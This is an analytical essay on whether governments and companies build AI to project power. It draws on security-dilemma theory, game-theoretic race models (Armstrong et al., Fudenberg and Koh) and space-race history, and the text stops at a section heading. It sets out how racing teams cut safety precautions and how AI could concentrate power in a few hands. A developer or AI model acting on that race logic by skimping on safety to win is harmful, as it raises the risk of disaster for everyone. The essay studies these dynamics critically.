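# Do governments and companies build AI to project power? The claim, the evidence and the risk of concentrated power

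## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as reading, planning, recognising faces or finding faults in software. Governments and companies give many reasons for funding it, including economic growth, medicine, science, profit and national security. Some critics and scholars discount most of these reasons and hold that states and companies build AI chiefly to gain power over others, much as the United States and the Soviet Union built rockets and satellites during the Cold War. Many of them also predict that AI will leave power in very few hands. Enthusiasts for AI draw similar comparisons, likening the work to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, according to AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

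Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. States and companies build AI chiefly to gain power.
2. AI delivers that power.
3. The power goes to whoever controls the AI systems.
4. The existing checks on power (elections, courts, rival states, competing firms, workers who can refuse) fail.
5. So power becomes concentrated.

Any of the first four steps could be false while the others hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes, in discussing the far worse outcome of human extinction, that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest. If someone gives steps 2, 3 and 4 a four-in-five chance each, assuming the steps before them, the chance that all three hold is only about one half. Step 1 does not enter that calculation, which is a first sign that the argument joins two separate claims.

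Steps 2 to 4 each have serious doubters. On step 2, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against AI far more intelligent than people. It also cites analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Step 3 assumes that somebody controls the systems, but Rendall and colleagues mainly worry that nobody will. Even if AI is obedient, whoever pays for it may not be the one who controls it. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* covers a warning that Western governments increasingly depend on private firms for strategic and security capabilities.

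Step 4 is the hardest to judge in advance. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that today's checks on power developed in a world that runs on human labour, where governments need taxpayers and a coup needs many willing helpers. It also concedes that people who hold power now will fight to keep it, and that mature democracies almost never suffer coups. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, a Business Times opinion piece written after the American midterm elections of November 2026, complains that AI companies alone decide whether their products are safe to release, but it expects the new Congress to have an opening to legislate, so on its account a weak check still exists.

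### Who makes the claim, and who welcomes it

Critics of the technology industry make this charge against companies. AI Now Institute, for example, describes investment in AI as "hoarding power for the few". Anti-militarists make it against armed forces and their suppliers. An article in Common Dreams objects to the Pentagon's wish for automated command-and-control systems, and World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* dismisses talk of defending democracy as cover for making money. Researchers who study catastrophic risk care more about the prediction than the motive, though Rendall and colleagues think it likely that the most powerful AIs will arise "at the behest of states seeking to expand their international influence".

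Others openly want AI built for national power. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a hostile article, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying "We should arm democracies with AI." In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Such statements are good evidence that some influential people want AI for power. They are weaker evidence about what governments do, because a recommendation to start a programme suggests that it doesn't exist yet.

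### Two claims in one argument

The *motive claim* (step 1) is that governments and companies build AI chiefly to gain offensive and defensive power. The *consequence claim* is that building AI, whatever the motive, will leave power in far fewer hands. Either claim can be true without the other.

The consequence claim can hold even if nobody seeks power. 80,000 Hours describes how automation could move income from workers to the owners of capital, or how one developer's AI could speed up its own research until competitors cannot catch up. More ordinary market forces could also concentrate power. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a speech reported in The Tribune's *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power* that a few AI companies could capture a disproportionate share of the gains, partly because only large firms can afford to keep investing.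 Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, fears that a crash like those of the railway age would let dominant firms absorb their rivals. A firm might buy a bankrupt competitor cheaply just to get its data centres.

States can build AI to project power without power becoming concentrated. If two states each build AI to dominate the other, and both succeed in building it but neither gains an edge, the motive claim is true of both and the result is an expensive balance. Power might also stay spread out because the technology spreads. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that progress could come to depend less on costly training, so that many more companies offer equally capable systems. It also acknowledges that AI-driven research might never produce the runaway lead that its concentration scenarios require.

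The motive matters even to someone who cares mainly about the consequence, because a builder who wants power has a reason to weaken the checks in step 4, while one who merely ends up with power may tolerate them. The two claims also call for different remedies. If fear of a rival state drives AI development, an agreement that reduces the fear should slow it. It would do little about concentration that comes from the cost of chips and the falling value of labour, where competition law and taxation would help more.

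### What counts as power

*Power projection* ordinarily means a state's capacity to deploy and sustain military forces outside its own territory. This definition fits AI poorly, because companies have no territory and cyberattacks can be carried out without troops. For AI, the term can be defined more widely as the ability to coerce, defend or deter beyond one's own borders or organisation.

Offensive power is the ability to seize, destroy or disable what others have, or to make them comply by threatening to do so. Defensive power is the ability to stop others from doing these things. The two can be hard to separate. For example, software that finds security flaws helps both those who want to repair them and those who want to exploit them, and one state's defences can frighten another into arming (the security dilemma). Economic power is control over money, goods or materials that others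 need, including the ability to withhold them. Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people, or to choose who makes them.

American strategists have traditionally counted diplomatic, informational, military and economic instruments of national power. Federation of American Scientists' *Strategy* (2018) describes a longer list from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that adds finance, intelligence, law and development. Each addition makes the motive claim easier to prove but less informative. If economic power counts, every company that builds AI to gain market share is building it for power. The motive claim is therefore worth testing only for offensive and defensive power. AI Now's charge is mostly about control over information, infrastructure and political allies, so it could be entirely correct even if this narrower claim were false.

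The consequence claim needs the wider range, because control can pass to a few people through markets and ministries as well as through armies. *Power concentration* is a shift of decisive military, economic or political control to a small number of people or organisations. Other definitions are less or more demanding. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks, defines power centralization as an AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unequal benefits and greater social inequality. Both *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, use that wording. A country with widening income gaps could meet this definition even if its elections were healthy. 80,000 Hours has a much more demanding definition in mind, in which a handful of people make all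 the important decisions about the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider the extreme case in which one country, company or person holds almost all global power.

Most real figures fall between these bars. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in November 2026 that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*. 80,000 Hours estimates that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Both figures can be correct, because the first measures an input and the second measures earnings. Whether owning that much computing capacity amounts to decisive control depends on whether governments could still tax the owners, regulate them, or take over the machines.

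### Motive, function and effect

A builder's motive is its reason for building a system, the system's function is what people can do with it, and its effect is what changes once they use it. Suppose a company trains a model to spot diseased crops in satellite images and sells the results to insurers. Its motive is revenue. An army finds that the same model, with some retraining, can spot mobile missile launchers, a function the company never had in mind. The army's rival then hides its launchers better, so the model has no effect on the military balance.

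The crop model is a *dual-use technology*, one that serves both civilian and military purposes. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, gives nearly the same definition for export control and includes software. Most general-purpose AI fits this definition, so a military function is poor evidence of a military motive. Türk told UN News (2026) that people use technological tools to exercise power, for good and for bad. That is surely right, but it doesn't explain why anyone built the tools.

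Inferring motives from effects is just as risky. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) advises readers to look past what the parties to the AI debate say and consider where their positions lead, and it concludes that the debate is really a contest over control. The advice is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but using it to identify motives would mean attributing a desire for power to almost everyone, since almost any position on a major technology would shift power towards somebody.

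### Three strengths of the motive claim

"They build it for power" can mean that power is one motive, that it is the largest motive, or that the investment would not happen without it. The last two are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. Suppose a project costs 100, and its backers expect 95 in revenue and value the military advantage at 10. Revenue is by far the larger motive, yet without the military advantage the project would lose money and nobody would build it. Now suppose the backers expect 120 in revenue and value the military advantage at 200. Power is the largest motive, but they would build the project for the revenue alone.

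Suppose an AI project costs C, and its backers place a value of P on the power it would bring and V on everything else. They build it if V + P is at least C. Power is one of their motives if P is above zero, and the largest if P exceeds the value they place on any other single motive. It is a necessary motive if V is less than C but V + P is at least C. In practice, nobody records these values separately, and they affect one another, because military strength can protect trade and profits can pay for arms. The distinction still matters for policy, because removing a necessary motive stops a project, while removing one that is the largest but not necessary may change only the project's purpose.

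Public statements rarely support more than the weakest version of the claim. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a passage in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stresses actions that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Both men treat international rivalry as a reason to build AI. Neither remark shows how much that reason matters to them, and talking about rivals also helps anyone who wants lighter regulation.

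### What "chiefly" counts

The answer also depends on which spending is counted. Suppose a government spends 10 units on AI, including 6 on defence, while private companies spend 90 hoping to earn revenue. Defence then accounts for 60% of public spending but only 6% of total spending. A critic of the industry could cite the first figure and a defender the second while agreeing on all the facts.

Both counts are incomplete. Public money better shows what governments want, but it misses the military value of systems that companies develop with private money and the state later buys. That is a large omission if governments depend on those companies as heavily as the Free Press Journal's article suggests. Counting all money shows the scale of the effort but treats a dollar spent on advertising software like a dollar spent on military targeting. It also leaves out favours such as permits and trade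 restrictions, which cost a treasury little and may decide whether a private investment goes ahead.

A third way is to count decisions. A president, a minister or a founder with a controlling vote can redirect sums far larger than any defence contract. If a few such people want power, their motives may explain more than the budget does. But private motives are hard to see, since two directors can vote for the same data centre, one for the revenue and the other to benefit the country.

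### Four tests

Conduct is easier to observe than motive, and four kinds of conduct bear on the claim.

The most straightforward evidence is how much a builder spends on military, intelligence and police uses compared with everything else. Spending is the best guide to whether power is the largest motive, but it is a poor guide to whether power is a necessary one, as the project with 95 in revenue shows. Dual use also makes spending hard to classify, because the same chips can serve a hospital and an air force on the same day.

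A builder's willingness to give up profit or scientific value for power is stronger evidence. Usually the same action serves both power and profit, so it doesn't show which one motivated the builder. But a government accepts a loss when it forbids its own firms to sell to a rival, as does a space agency when it chooses a mission that will impress an adversary over one that would teach scientists more. A builder who accepts such a loss values power at least as much as what it gives up. However, a company that gives up sales this year may still be seeking profit, if it expects its government's favour to make up for them later.

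How governments and companies treat those who refuse military work can also be evidence. An ordinary customer whose supplier declines an order finds another supplier, so a government that punishes the supplier cares about more than the order. A company that dismisses staff who object, when it could move them to other projects, likewise cares about more than getting the work done. But there are other possible explanations, such as a political quarrel or a wish to deter further refusals.

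The last test is whether investment falls when the threat falls. It comes closest to testing whether power is the necessary motive, because the motive is removed while most other things stay the same. The relevant threat is the one decision-makers believe in. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), while many in Washington speak as though the race were on. If that judgement is right, American spending may follow the belief more closely than it follows China's actions. Spending that continues after a threat ends counts against the necessary-motive version of the claim, but not conclusively, because contractors, jobs and habit can keep a programme going after its purpose has gone. The current AI boom has taken place entirely during Sino-American rivalry, so for now this test depends on older programmes whose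 rival weakened or disappeared.

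## What theories of rivalry and of the firm predict

A government that fears attack and a government that hopes to dominate its neighbours may want the same AI systems, so it can be hard to infer a government's motive from what it builds. Political scientists have studied this problem since the early nuclear age, mostly with armies, fleets and missiles in mind, and economists have studied a similar one among firms. Their theories predict what conduct each motive would produce, and where different motives would produce the same conduct, but they cannot settle what any particular builder wants.

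### The security dilemma

John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) gave an early account of how groups can compete for power even if they all want only safety. Groups that live side by side, with no higher authority over them, have to worry about attack and domination. They acquire power to protect themselves, which makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours prepare for the worst in turn.

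*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. In one of its examples, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. States can rarely protect themselves the way a household can with window bars, which alarm no one except burglars.

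Jervis's analysis depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. If attacking is easier and the preparations look alike, even contented states behave like aggressors. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. If defending is easier and the preparations look different, a peaceful state can make itself safe without alarming anyone, and others can recognise an aggressor by what it buys. Jervis thought that for most of history defending has been easier, but outsiders could not easily tell whether an army was meant for attack or defence.

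AI probably fails the second condition. Jervis observed that a new railway or port alarms other states more if it has no commercial value, because then its owner can only want it for military reasons. A data centre's commercial value should make it less alarming than a missile silo, but also a poorer guide to intentions, since an aggressor and a peaceful trading nation would both want one. It is harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence, and the answer may differ between, for example, cyberattacks and the defence of a border.

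Governments also make the dilemma worse by failing to notice it. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. A government that reasons this way will treat a rival's objections as proof of bad intentions and arm further.

### Greedy and defensive states

Some states want more than safety. The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a state *greedy* if it would want to expand even when perfectly safe, though it may want security too. He explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that the usual words, "expansionist" and "aggressive", don't distinguish greedy states from those that take territory because they feel insecure.

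According to Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics*, three things determine a state's strategy: its motives, its material position (its power and how easily it can defend itself), and what it knows about its rival's motives. In a 2011 summary of the theory for the university magazine GW Research, he traced much of the Cold War dispute between American hawks and doves to their different views of Soviet motives. Hawks wanted to deter the Soviet Union because they believed it was greedy, while doves wanted to reassure it because they thought it was mostly insecure.

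A simple game shows why it is hard to tell from what a state builds whether it is greedy or defensive. Two states each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a powerful AI system. If both refrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both build, each gets 2, because both have spent heavily without gaining an advantage. A state that refrains while its rival builds gets 0. The two types of state differ only in their payoff from building alone. A greedy state gets 4, because it can then take what it wants. A defensive state gets 2.5, because it is safe but has paid for a system it would prefer not to need.

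| The state's choice | Payoff if the rival refrains | Payoff if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Build, if greedy | 4 | 2 |
| Build, if defensive | 2.5 | 2 |

Let p be the greedy state's estimate of the probability that its rival will build. Building is then worth 2p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 2p, to the greedy state, and refraining is worth 3(1 − p), or 3 − 3p. Building is worth more by 1 + p, which is always positive, so the greedy state builds whatever it expects its rival to do.

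For the defensive state, building is worth 2p + 2.5(1 − p), or 2.5 − 0.5p, and refraining is again worth 3 − 3p. It builds if

2.5 − 0.5p > 3 − 3p

2.5p > 0.5

p > 0.2.

So a defensive state builds if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to build. It builds even when it is 75% sure that its rival won't, although it would most prefer that neither state built.

A defensive state has more reason to build if it thinks its rival might build out of fear. Suppose it sees only a 10% chance that its rival is greedy, which is not enough to make it build. If it also thinks that a defensive rival would build out of fear 15% of the time, the total chance that the rival builds is 10% plus 15% of the remaining 90%, or 23.5%, which is enough to make the state build.

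The two sets of payoffs match games that Jervis used. The greedy state's preferences are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The defensive state's are those of the Stag Hunt, in which hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will chase a rabbit instead. Officials have reasoned in much this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that favoured building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but left out the possibility that neither would.

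### What building reveals

Both greedy and defensive states may build, so an observer cannot infer the motive from building alone. How much the observer learns depends on how frightened a defensive state would have been in the same position. Suppose the observer starts with a 30% belief that a state is greedy. If nine in ten defensive states would also have built, seeing the state build raises that belief only to about 32%. If only one in ten would have built, it rises to about 81%. The observer learns much more from restraint, because in this game a greedy state never refrains.

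A better test is to see whether a state's conduct changes when its circumstances do. Suppose the payoff from refraining while its rival builds were 1.5 instead of 0, perhaps because the state had good defences or could catch up quickly. The defensive state would then build only if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to build, while the greedy state would build as before. The earlier test of whether investment falls when the threat falls is based on this reasoning.

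Much of the argument about whether to race is over that payoff for refraining alone. Jervis describes the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb in these terms. Opponents of the programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would mean almost certain catastrophe. Neither side needed to be greedy to hold its view. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who want their country to race see the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it disputes the payoffs. It holds that they overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

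The division between the two kinds of state is also less clear than it is in the game. Glaser points out that a purely defensive state facing a greedy rival may come to want expansion, because expanding would make it safer. It would then have the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma and behave like a greedy state until the rival changed. Some of his colleagues in game theory objected that payoffs should not vary with the type of opponent, and he conceded that a proper treatment would need a game with several rounds. Glaser also reports and rejects a more basic objection from Randall Schweller, that if one state really is greedy, the others face an aggressor rather than a security dilemma.

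The distinction still matters for policy. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, whereas threatening an insecure one can make matters worse. In 2011 he was fairly optimistic about the United States and China because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons made both easy to defend, though he thought Taiwan a serious danger. His optimism carries over to AI only if AI leaves those defences intact, and the ocean does little to stop a cyberattack.

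Building can also be a mistake. Glaser accepts that an arms race is sometimes a state's best option, but he judges that three such choices left the states that made them less secure: Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War, Japan's naval race with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to build multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s. So a state that builds AI against its own interests may be motivated by neither greed nor reasonable fear.

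### Racing to be first

In the game above, each state chooses only whether to build, but in practice builders also choose how carefully to build. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions in determining who wins.

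A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the others. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

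s = μ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also work out the probability when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ set at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
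| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity raises the danger in every case, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to about 0.5%.

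More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals', because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. In the rows with enmity at 0.5, however, the risk is slightly lower when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

Enmity in the model measures how much a team minds losing, whatever the reason. A company that would lose its market, a scientist who would lose the credit and a state that would lose its independence could all have the same enmity, and they would all cut the same corners. A reckless race is therefore poor evidence that the racers want power.

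### What rivals can see

The numbers in the table depend on some strong assumptions. Every team's payoff from a disaster is zero, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this implies a disaster hurts all teams equally. Teams also choose only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As the leading firm advances, it risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

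Each firm weighs how fast further development would raise its profits against the annual risk of disaster. Suppose that risk is 10%. A firm whose rival has barely started might raise its profits by only 8% with another year's work, so it stops. If the rival is level, pulling ahead might raise the firm's profits by 20%, so it carries on. Competition can push development beyond the point where a monopolist would stop, even though both firms seek only profit.

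If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race still ends, because each knows that its rival will follow once the danger is high enough. If they learn of a stop only after a long delay, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. The same may happen if they distrust each other enough, since neither will stop for a rival that it believes would never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can at first do harm, because a firm that can quickly confirm a rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

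This is consistent with the earlier finding that information can be dangerous, because Armstrong and colleagues considered knowledge of rivals' capabilities, whereas Fudenberg and Koh consider knowledge of whether rivals have stopped. A treaty inspector who reported only that a data centre had shut down would provide the useful kind of information and little of the harmful kind.

In the bleaker model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second removes most of the value of waiting. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that rivals need not race when they can watch and trust each other. People seem to respond to rivalry similarly to the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants,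 attributes unsafe choices more to competition than to a general taste for risk.

### A model of AI sovereignty

Race models cover little of what states need to compete. Clancy and Naugle (2026) try to address this in *AI Sovereignty* using system dynamics, a method that represents a problem as a set of quantities that raise or lower one another. They define *AI sovereignty* as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies.

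The model starts with a cabinet of AI chips and the electricity and water it needs, then scales up to data centres and a nation's total computing capacity. Growth in AI creates shortages of chips, power, water and skilled workers. These shortages prompt investment, but growth stalls if the new capacity arrives too late. A country can have plenty of chips and still lack the electricity to run them. It can get around some of these limits by using foreign data centres, models or workers.

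Clancy and Naugle then add a rival to the model. The threat leads the nation to put more resources into AI, including electricity and water, while the rival tries to hold the nation back through cyberattacks, economic pressure, diplomacy or physical strikes on data centres. The model is symmetrical, so the rival feels threatened too, and the result is a security dilemma.

They usefully distinguish power from sovereignty. If a country can draw on 10 units of computing capacity but controls only 4 of them, its AI power is 10 and its sovereignty is 40%. It looks strong, but others could cut off the remaining 6 units.

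The model is a qualitative diagram of causes and effects, which Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned into a simulation. Such a diagram can show that an explanation is coherent, where feedback might occur and which shortages a government or its enemy might target. Because it does not measure the strength of each link, it cannot be used to determine whether rivalry or ordinary commercial demand drives more of the growth.

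Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that this will lead to strategic competition, so their model isn't evidence that states build AI for power either. They acknowledge that both assumptions are debatable, and they list better economic prospects among the reasons a nation might want AI sovereignty. Their diagram does suggest what to look for. If rivalry matters most, a country's investment should follow its rival's capacity more closely than it follows demand from its own customers.

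### Prestige, budgets and growth

States also have reasons to build AI that involve neither fear nor greed, such as prestige. Jervis quotes Winston Churchill, then head of the British navy, complaining that small countries were buying great warships for international standing when they did not need them for their own safety. "It is sport to them," he wrote, whereas for Britain the same ships could be a mortal threat. A state that wants prestige should favour achievements that foreigners can see and admire, as the United States did with Apollo. It has little use for a secret capability, and it may lose interest once someone else has achieved the same thing first. Prestige can also bring influence, so it is hard to separate completely from power.

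Another explanation is bureaucratic interest. Ministries, laboratories and contractors want budgets, and Jervis notes that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes it especially hard for peaceful states to cooperate. This explanation predicts that spending will continue after a threat has gone and will go to agencies and districts with political influence. It also predicts that warnings about foreign rivals will often come from people who would receive the money.

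Economic growth is the most obvious alternative motive. A government that mainly wants growth should spend on training, infrastructure and the use of AI in ordinary firms. It should also be willing to sell AI abroad, even to a rival, if the price is high enough.

Growth and budgets can lead a defensive state to build AI even when its rival holds back. Suppose that building brings the state an extra 0.6 in jobs and growth, whatever its rival does. Building is then worth 3.1 against 3 for restraint if the rival holds back, and 2.6 against 0 if the rival builds, so the state builds in either case. It now behaves exactly like the greedy state, though it has no wish to dominate and still prefers mutual restraint, at 3, to a race, at 2.6. This situation may be common because AI has so many civilian uses.

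### Ding's diffusion theory

Growth and power also overlap, because rich countries can afford strong armies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the economic balance between states shifts with how widely each one spreads *general-purpose technologies*, which many industries can use, such as electricity or computing. He thinks this matters more than inventing and dominating the most important new industries, a common explanation for why countries rise.

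Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. Britain did well in the first largely because it had many mechanics who could put machinery to work across different trades. In the second, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-based manufacturing through its economy. In the late twentieth century, Japan was very strong in consumer electronics and semiconductors, but it did not overtake the United States, which made wider use of computers. In each case, he gives much of the credit to institutions that trained many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant inventors.

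If he is right, Clancy and Naugle's measures may mislead, because they count computing capacity and frontier models but capture the spread of AI through the economy only indirectly. A country with modest laboratories but millions of capable users could gain more power in the long run than its score suggests.

Ding's theory also makes it harder to infer a government's motives from its budget. A government that wanted power and accepted his argument would spend heavily on technical colleges and on helping small firms adopt AI, and so would one that cared only about prosperity. Civilian spending therefore doesn't disprove the motive claim. A government that instead puts most of its effort into reaching the frontier first may want a particular military advantage, or it may believe the older theory.

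The theory also counts against the consequence claim. If power comes from slow adoption across a whole economy, a single laboratory's lead is worth less, and other countries have time to copy the technology. But Ding's cases took decades, partly because people had to learn new skills. AI that could do the work of the engineers who install it might spread much faster. His theory also deals with long-run economic strength, so it is little help in judging a sudden advantage in cyberwarfare, which could matter before the rest of the economy had changed.

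### Why companies build

Companies can lose their market or see a rival gain control of a technology they consider dangerous. Theories of why they build AI stress profit, market dominance, founders' ambition and fear of what a rival would do with the technology.

A company that seeks profit should invest until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. It should sell to hospitals, advertisers and armies according to what they pay, and invest less when demand is lower than expected. It might turn down a military contract, but only if the work would drive away more valuable customers or staff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a company may still take part in a dangerous race.

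A company that wants to dominate its market would be expected to accept losses now, charge low prices, buy competitors and sign exclusive deals for chips or electricity. It might take a military contract at a loss to keep a rival out. But dominance often leads to profit later, so a company seeking long-run profit may do all of this too. Its behavior after its rivals have gone is better evidence of its motive. If it then raises prices, it probably wanted the profit, but if it keeps spending more to keep out new competitors than they could cost it, it seems to value control for its own sake.

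Founders may want things that their shareholders do not. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote of the entrepreneur's dream of founding a private kingdom. A founder with that dream is likely to keep voting control even when giving it up would raise money more cheaply, and to refuse to sell the company at a price that any ordinary investor would accept. Such a founder might also want military customers, even for small contracts, because they bring access to presidents and generals.

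Companies face their own version of the security dilemma when they fear that a rival will control powerful AI. Someone who believes that powerful AI is coming anyway may found a company to keep it from people who would use it worse, but this gives rivals one more competitor to worry about. A company with this motive can be expected to be willing to stop if its rivals verifiably stop, to support rules that bind itself, and to choose its customers partly by what they would do with the power.

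Fudenberg and Koh recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when somebody asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer that, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit the preferences of a defensive state, but an executive who wanted to win regardless of the consequences could say the same, because the answers commit nobody to anything while no such agreement is on offer. It would be stronger evidence if a company paid for inspections of its own data centres or accepted a limit that reduced its sales.

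Fear is not necessarily a safer motive than ambition. Suppose two teams race under Armstrong and colleagues' rules, with μ at 0.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both fear a rival's success, valuing it at 0.5 and their own at 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both are ambitious instead, valuing a rival's success at 1 and their own at 1.5, the chance is only 25%. The gap between winning and losing is the same in both cases, but ambitious teams have more to lose if their own AI goes wrong.

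Most companies have a mix of these motives because a founder may want control while the investors want a return and some of the engineers mainly fear a competitor. Frontier AI is expensive, so investors have a good deal of influence. A founder who wants power can usually build only as much as investors will fund in the hope of profit, unless a government provides the money.

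## Historical cases: space programmes, early AI research and the East India Company

Once a programme is decades old, historians can read what officials said in private and see what happened to its funding after the rival was gone. Nobody can do either for AI yet, so people who claim that governments and companies build AI to project power rely on older cases, above all the space race.

A chosen case can prove that something is possible. For example, one company that acquired an army proves that companies can do so. A case can also refute a claim that something always happens. But it can't show how often something happens, because the person making the argument chose it to fit. Suppose that 10 of the 50 largest state technology programmes since 1900 were chiefly about arms. A critic could cite only those 10 and a defender only the other 40, and both could describe their cases accurately.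 Space is the critics' favourite example, so evidence from its history against the motive claim deserves extra weight.

### From missiles to satellites

Sputnik was launched into orbit on 4 October 1957 by the R-7, a missile that Sergei Korolev's design bureau had built to carry a thermonuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. The R-7 had flown its full range for the first time only six weeks earlier. Soviet warheads were heavy, so the rocket had to be powerful, and it could lift more into orbit than any American rocket of the time. It was a poor missile, because crews needed many hours to prepare it on an exposed pad, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful before moving on to better designs.

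The state paid for a missile, but the satellite was largely Korolev's idea. He had dreamed of spaceflight since the 1930s and persuaded the leadership to spare him a rocket. *Pravda* reported the launch modestly the next morning and proclaimed a triumph only after it caused alarm abroad. American launchers also came from missiles, and John Glenn rode an Atlas into orbit in 1962. But the Saturn V that took Apollo to the Moon was far too large for any warhead, and the armed forces never found a use for it.

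CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme, fits the motive claim much better. President Eisenhower approved it in 1958, and the CIA and the Air Force disguised it as a scientific programme called Discoverer. The satellites dropped capsules of exposed film, which aircraft caught in mid-air. The first successful flight, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. The government did not declassify the programme until 1995, and it would not have kept it secret for so long if the aim had been prestige.

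Even the civilian satellites had a military purpose. The historian Walter McDougall recounts in *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985) that Eisenhower's officials wanted a scientific satellite to fly before any military one, to establish that satellites could lawfully pass over other countries. Sputnik set that precedent before the United States had launched a satellite.

CORONA partly calmed the rivalry. Americans had feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Later satellites let each side count the other's missiles, which made arms-control treaties easier to check. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is the useful kind of information. But the same photographs also gave American bombers their targets, so Soviet generals had no reason to feel calmer.

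### The Moon base that nobody built

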